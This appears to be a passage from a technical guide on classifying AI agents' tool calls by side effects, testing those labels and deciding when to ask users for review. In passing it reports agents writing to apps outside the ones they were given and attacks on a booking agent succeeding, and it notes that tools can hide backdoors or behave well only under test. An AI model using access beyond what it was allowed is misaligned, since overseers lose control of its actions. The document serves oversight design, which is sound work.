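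The improvement justifies fewer prompts, but not removing the one before a payment. No attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the true rate could still be about 2%. In another test, with 15 attempts per scenario, attacks on Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time. An agent can also make a bad purchase without any attacker, by misreading a date or choosing the wrong one of two similar hotels.

A better model raises the threshold for a review. Suppose it makes one wrong booking in 200 instead of one in 20, so *L* falls from €10 to €1. The threshold then rises from 0.0125 to 0.125, and some uncertain clicks no longer need a review. The booking still needs one because its *p* is 0.99. With the same invented costs, reviewing the booking would stop being worthwhile only if the model made fewer than about one wrong booking in 1,600.

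The builder can also reduce interruptions without giving up the check. The agent can do its research without cookies, so that fewer page loads need a decision. It can ask once, just before payment, and show the room, the dates, the total price and the cancellation deadline. One detailed question is more likely to get the user's attention than ten vague ones. To find out whether users notice the details, the builder can occasionally insert a prompt with a wrong date, in a test that can't charge anyone, and count how many users reject it.

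Stalled tasks are a harder problem, because an agent that asks a question at midnight may wait until morning, and the last room may be gone by then. The expected cost of this delay should be included in *r*. If waiting brings a 5% chance of losing a €40 saving, the cost of a review rises from €0.10 to €2.10, and *r*/*q* is about €2.63. "Continue" has an expected loss of only €0.35, so it should run without a review, but the booking should still wait for one because its expected loss is nearly €10.

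If even that wait is too long, the user can give permission in advance, with limits that code can check. For example, the user might allow the agent to book any room in a certain district for under €150 a night, provided cancellation is free until the day before arrival. The program compares the payment request and the site's terms with these limits, and asks the user only if something doesn't match.

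## Testing labels against what calls do

A builder who has a test environment can make a call there and see what it changes. This helps check every kind of declared evidence, since even an honest author's description may not match the code, as Shi and colleagues found. Running a tool can also work where code analysis fails. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compares the two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The code analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, while running the servers in a sandbox exposed all nine. The analyser probably missed the JavaScript servers because of its limited language support, whereas a sandbox test doesn't depend on the language.

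### Comparing the state before and after

Suppose a booking server's `search_rooms` tool has the label retrieval. The builder can test it in five steps:

1. Reset the test site to a known state.
2. Record the state, wait a few seconds, and record it again. Any difference arises without the call.
3. Make the call.
4. Record the state once more and list everything added, deleted or changed since the previous recording.
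5. Remove the differences that also appeared in step 2, and those the builder has decided not to count, such as access logs.

| Record | Before the call | After the call | Evidence of a side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of room 12 | free | held | yes |
| Entries in the access log | 840 | 841 | no, by the builder's rule |
| Server clock | 10:04:10 | 10:04:13 | no, it also changes without the call |

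In this invented result, the tool holds a room, so the label is wrong. The wait in step 2 is a control, like the request without parameters in the study by Golinelli and colleagues. To test idempotence, the builder repeats the call and checks whether the state changes again.

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, applies a strict version of this comparison. Each task lists the expected changes, and any other insertion, deletion or update counts as a side effect and reduces the score to zero. For a call labelled as retrieval, the list is empty. The comparison is also useful for calls already labelled side-effecting. It would show, for example, if a booking call also signed the guest up for a newsletter. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses the comparison on 507 business tasks to catch duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

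Both benchmarks compare states only at the end of a task. If an agent holds a room and later releases it, the final state may show no trace of the hold. To label individual calls, the builder has to record the state after each one, as the test environment in *SABER* (2026) does for shell commands and MCP calls. In one of its examples, an agent can choose between two plausible tools, and the recorded changes clearly show that one moves some files and updates a log while the other deletes a shared cache folder.

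### A GET before and after the call

A builder who can't read the database can inspect the state with the API's GET requests. Sahin and Arcuri (2026) automated such tests in *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios*. They added nine oracles, which are rules for deciding whether a response reveals a fault, to EvoMaster, a program that generates tests for web APIs. They ran it on 36 open-source APIs, with five one-hour runs per API.

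| Oracle | What counts as a fault | Faults found, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-working delete | a GET still returns the resource after a successful DELETE | 13.4 |
| Side effects of a failed modification | a rejected PUT or PATCH changes the resource anyway | 0 |
| Repeated create | the same PUT reports creating a resource twice | 0.8 |
| Misleading create | a PUT reports creating a resource that already existed | 0.8 |
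| Partial update | a PUT changes only part of a resource instead of replacing it | 9.9 |
| Non-idempotent PUT | repeating a PUT changes the state again | 4.6 |
| Invalid merge-patch | a PATCH changes fields that the request left out | 0 |
| Invalid location | the server gives an address that doesn't work | 1.2 |
| Invalid allow | the server and the interface description list different methods | 133.0 |

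Sahin and Arcuri report 166 faults, all of which they checked by hand. Most are mismatched lists of methods, and 67 of those come from a single API. The total is therefore a poor guide to how often APIs have unexpected side effects.

The oracle for failed modifications comes closest to a test for side effects. Suppose a PUT request would change the number of guests on a booking but includes an invalid date, so the server rejects it. The test fetches the booking before and after the request. If the booking now shows the new number of guests, the server saved part of a request that it reported as rejected.

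Some fields, such as timestamps, change by themselves. This oracle therefore reports a fault only if a value has disappeared or a field has taken on the value in the rejected request. That rule doesn't work for idempotence, because a request may change a field it doesn't mention, as when a deposit changes an account's balance. To test idempotence, Sahin and Arcuri compare only numbers, true-or-false values and the lengths of lists, and ignore text. A test for side effects shouldn't ignore text, or it would miss a room whose status changes from "free" to "held". With the control in step 2, the builder can ignore only the fields that change by themselves.

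In an API for tracking work assignments, the researchers found a PUT that added a new entry every time. The HTTP standard defines PUT as idempotent, so software between the client and the server may resend the request after a timeout. The resent request would create a second assignment. A classifier that infers idempotence from the method would label this call safe to retry.

None of the nine oracles tests whether a GET is safe, although Sahin and Arcuri mention encountering APIs that create resources in response to a GET. A builder can test a GET by reading other resources before and after it, but it is hard to know which resources to read. A PUT to `/bookings/4711` should change that booking, whereas an unexpected side effect of a search could appear anywhere. If the builder has access to the database, comparing its full contents before and after the call is more reliable.

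The test call also has to succeed. On average, EvoMaster got a successful response from only 65% of an API's endpoints. A booking request that fails because the date is invalid may never reach the code that holds a room, so an unchanged state after a failed call is little evidence that the label "retrieval" is correct.

### Effects that the comparison misses

Even a complete copy of the database doesn't contain everything a call can affect.

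| Effect | Why the comparison misses it | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| An email or text message | it leaves the test system | send all messages to a fake mail or text service and count them |
| A change at another company | the other company stores the record | replace its service with a stand-in that logs requests |
| A delayed job | it runs after the last recording | wait until the job queue is empty, or move the test clock forward |
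| An effect of certain arguments | the test used others | try each option, and extreme values |
| An effect on certain accounts | the test account is different | repeat the call with new and old accounts, with and without a stored card |

Messages deserve particular attention because agents may send them through apps outside the ones they were given. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found that agents wrote to such apps in 23.9% of runs. Of these writes, 97.1% created or sent something, most often an email or a text to the person who had asked for the task. A comparison limited to the apps the agents were given would have missed all of these writes.

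Turning off the network, as the *SABER* environment does for the agent's commands, prevents harm during a test. But a call that needs another server then fails, and the builder may wrongly conclude that it has no effect. The builder can instead pause the request, as with clicks in a browser. *ShellVis* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for shell scripts, suggests letting the user type in the response they expect, so that the script can continue without sending the request.

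Testing can prove that a call has a side effect, but it can't prove that a call never has one, because some tools may deliberately hide what they do. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a method for recognising a tool by its responses to test calls. By reading data back after each update, the method can distinguish two tools that have identical descriptions but write data differently. But a tool with a back door that opens only for an attacker's secret code would pass every ordinary test. A tool could also detect test traffic and behave well only during tests.

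### Building a labelled test set

To measure how often a classifier is wrong, the builder needs calls with known labels. These should come from many tools and sites, with a cap on each so that one busy site doesn't determine the result. Ambiguous calls should make up a larger share than in ordinary traffic, because the classifier is most likely to fail on them. Some sites should appear only in the final test, since WebGuard's trained model did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of website.

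Two annotators should label every call independently, without seeing the classifier's label. They can carry out risky actions in a test environment, whereas WebGuard's annotators usually had to judge such actions by eye. The builder should record both labels and the reasons for any disagreement, and keep the disputed calls, because dropping them would make the test easier than real use.

Reviewing only the calls on which the annotators and the classifier disagree can bias the labels. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), for example, an annotator labelled 98 model outputs without seeing an automated classifier's verdicts. A second round reconsidered only the 13 labels that disagreed with the classifier, and all ten that changed moved towards its verdict. Many of these changes were probably right, since the annotator had often stopped reading before reaching the relevant part.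 But this procedure can't find cases where the annotator and classifier agreed on the wrong label, so a review should also include a random sample of agreements.

Over-sampling also means that the builder has to weight the results. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 logged calls, and the annotators check 200 with each label:

| Classifier's label | Calls in the log | Side effects among 200 checked | Estimated side effects in the log |
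|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8,500 | 2 | 85 |
| Ambiguous | 500 | 80 | 200 |
| Side-effecting | 1,000 | 180 | 900 |

In the test set, the classifier labelled two of 262 side-effecting calls as retrieval, or 0.8%. In the whole log, it mislabelled an estimated 85 of 1,185 such calls this way, or 7.2%. That estimate depends on just two calls. Allowing for chance among the calls labelled retrieval alone, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to over 20%, so the builder should check many more of them.

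### Measuring the errors

Testing a classifier that can answer "ambiguous" involves three measures: the share of side-effecting calls it labels as reads, the share of reads it labels as side-effecting, and the share of all calls it labels ambiguous. The third is needed because a classifier that labeled every call ambiguous would score perfectly on the first two.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 calls, of which 950 only read:

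| What the call does | Labelled retrieval | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled side-effecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads | 880 | 40 | 30 | 950 |
| Has a side effect | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The classifier labels 910 of the 1,000 calls correctly, so its overall accuracy is 91%, but it misses 10 of the 50 side effects, or 20%. A program that labels every call as retrieval would be 95% accurate and miss all 50. Accuracy depends mostly on the 950 easy cases, so missed side effects, the errors that matter most, barely lower it.

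The false-alarm rate is 3.2% (30 out of 950), and 5% of the calls remain ambiguous. If the operator follows the conservative default and also checks ambiguous calls, 110 calls need a check, and 70 of them only read. So nearly two thirds of the checks are unnecessary, although the false-alarm rate looks low.

A small study of a different classifier had the same problem. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a set of rules for finding faults in agents' work agreed with a human annotator in 24 of 27 cases (89%). But 21 of the 27 cases contained no fault, and the rules caught only three of the six that did.

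### What no misses can establish

Suppose a classifier misses none of the 300 side-effecting calls in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the calls are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *m* = 1%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a 1% miss rate, an agent that makes 10,000 side-effecting calls a month would make about 100 of them without the intended check.

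If the classifier misses none of *n* side-effecting calls, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such calls. If only 5% of traffic has side effects, a random sample would need about 60,000 calls to include that many. Over-sampling side-effecting calls reduces the number of calls to label, but the builder can't draw them only from calls the classifier has flagged, because that would exclude every miss.

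The common formula for a margin of error is useless when the observed rate, *m*, is zero. It uses the square root of *m*(1 − *m*)/*n*, so the margin is also zero, which would imply that the classifier is certainly perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

The calls also have to be independent, which they rarely are if many come from one site. If the 300 calls come from ten sites, and the classifier gets either all or none of a site's calls right, the test amounts to ten observations. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 26%, not 1%. Real results usually fall in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error in two popular tests of language models.

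The limit also doesn't account for effects the test can't detect. When a drug trial reports no harm, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For the 300 calls, that means asking whether the annotators checked for emails and delayed jobs as well as changes in the database.

### Mitch, an earlier classifier of web requests

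Security researchers faced a similar classification problem before language-model agents existed. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes a user's browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in, for example to change the user's email address. To test a site for this weakness, a tester needs to know which requests are worth forging.

Calzavara, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Mitch*, trained a classifier to find sensitive requests without access to the site's code. They counted a request as sensitive if it needed a login and made a security-relevant change visible in the browser. They created accounts on 60 popular websites and labelled 5,828 GET and POST requests, 939 of them sensitive. Two researchers did the labelling and left out the few requests they disagreed on.

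The classifier started from 49 features. Five describe the request's size and parameters, two record whether it is a GET or a POST, and 42 record whether each of 21 words, such as "delete" or "pay", occurs in the path or in the parameter names. The best version combined 500 decision trees and used 45 of the features. Length and number of parameters were the most useful. Sensitive requests had a median of four parameters, compared with one for the others.

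Calzavara and colleagues compared it with the rules of two earlier tools, BEAP and CsFire, on 583 requests that they hadn't used for training. The false-alarm rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Requests it flags | Missed sensitive requests | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAP, best setting | every POST | 11% | about 40% |
| CsFire, best setting | every POST, and every GET with parameters | 3% | about 75% |
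| Mitch | those its decision trees select | 33% | about 4% |

The researchers preferred Mitch because it had the best balance between missed sensitive requests and false alarms. That makes sense for a tester who has to examine every flagged request by hand. For an agent's safeguard, missing a third of the sensitive requests would be much worse than raising many false alarms, so BEAP's simple rule might be the better starting point.

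BEAP's result also gives a rough estimate of how often the method rule misses a change. About 5% of the GET requests and 30% of the POST requests in the dataset were sensitive. These shares don't carry over directly to an agent's traffic, because the researchers deliberately looked for sensitive functions and ignored changes they couldn't see. They also split the requests at random rather than by site, so Mitch may do worse on new sites.

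The complete tool replays each request the classifier flags from a second account and under other conditions, then compares the responses. On 20 websites, it reported 47 possible weaknesses, of which 35 were real, and missed seven that the researchers found by hand. Four of the seven involved requests that return an empty response whether or not they succeed, so comparing responses couldn't reveal the change.

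*Machine Learning for Web Vulnerability Detection* (Calzavara, Conti and colleagues, 2020) later presented the approach as a general method for finding weaknesses in websites. A survey, *Machine Learning for Detection and Mitigation of Web Vulnerabilities and Web Attacks* (2023), criticised the restriction to visible changes and pointed out that replaying requests may alter the application's data. An agent's builder should therefore replay requests only on a test site or with a dedicated account.

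### Signs of failure in operation

A classifier can pass its tests and still fail in use, so the operator should watch for three signs.

An operator who also runs the server can check whether calls labeled "read" change the database. The agent attaches an identifier to each call, and the server stores it with every change the call makes. If a change carries the identifier of a "read" call, it is either a missed side effect or a change the builder has decided not to count as a write.

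Some web software can expose such writes automatically. Ruby on Rails' *Multiple Databases with Active Record* describes a setting that chooses between the main database and a copy for reading, based on the HTTP method and recent writes. Under this setting, a GET that writes needs special code to reach the main database. The forum post *Route queries automatically* gives the example of a page that updates the time someone last viewed a blog. Searching for that special code is a quick way to find GETs that write. The setting won't expose all of them, because Rails sends a user's GETs to the main database for two seconds after that user writes something.

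Two bookings for the same guest, room and dates, made within a few minutes of each other, suggest that a call was retried because someone wrongly labelled it idempotent. Kovalenko and Redchych instruct their agents never to repeat a call that creates, sends or pays. An operator can search the logs for violations of that rule, but should also search the bookings, because software between the agent and the server may have resent the request.

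According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, which would mean that the agent asks too often. But users may also have stopped reading the prompts. To test this, Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% caught it. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, about 5% caught it. Anthropic used these figures to argue for its automatic reviewer, but they are a strong reason not to treat a high approval rate as evidence that labels are correct.

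### When to relabel

A label applies to the version of the tool or page that the builder examined. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool hasn't changed since they approved it. The catalogue recommends storing a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each approved definition. If the name, description, input schema or flags change, the hash changes, and the client can return the tool to the conservative default until someone retests it.

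A new version of the tool should also trigger a test, even if its description hasn't changed. The hash can't reveal every new version, because a server may load part of its code from elsewhere while it runs. The builder should therefore repeat a few before-and-after tests on a schedule, such as weekly, and more often for tools that can spend money.

Websites need a different check because ads and prices change the page constantly. For each form, the builder can store the address, method, field names and button text, and discard the label if any of these changes. This would catch a redesign that moves the payment from step 3 to step 2, but not a site that keeps the same form and starts holding rooms when guests click "Continue". Only another test, or a complaint from a guest who couldn't book the room, would reveal that change.
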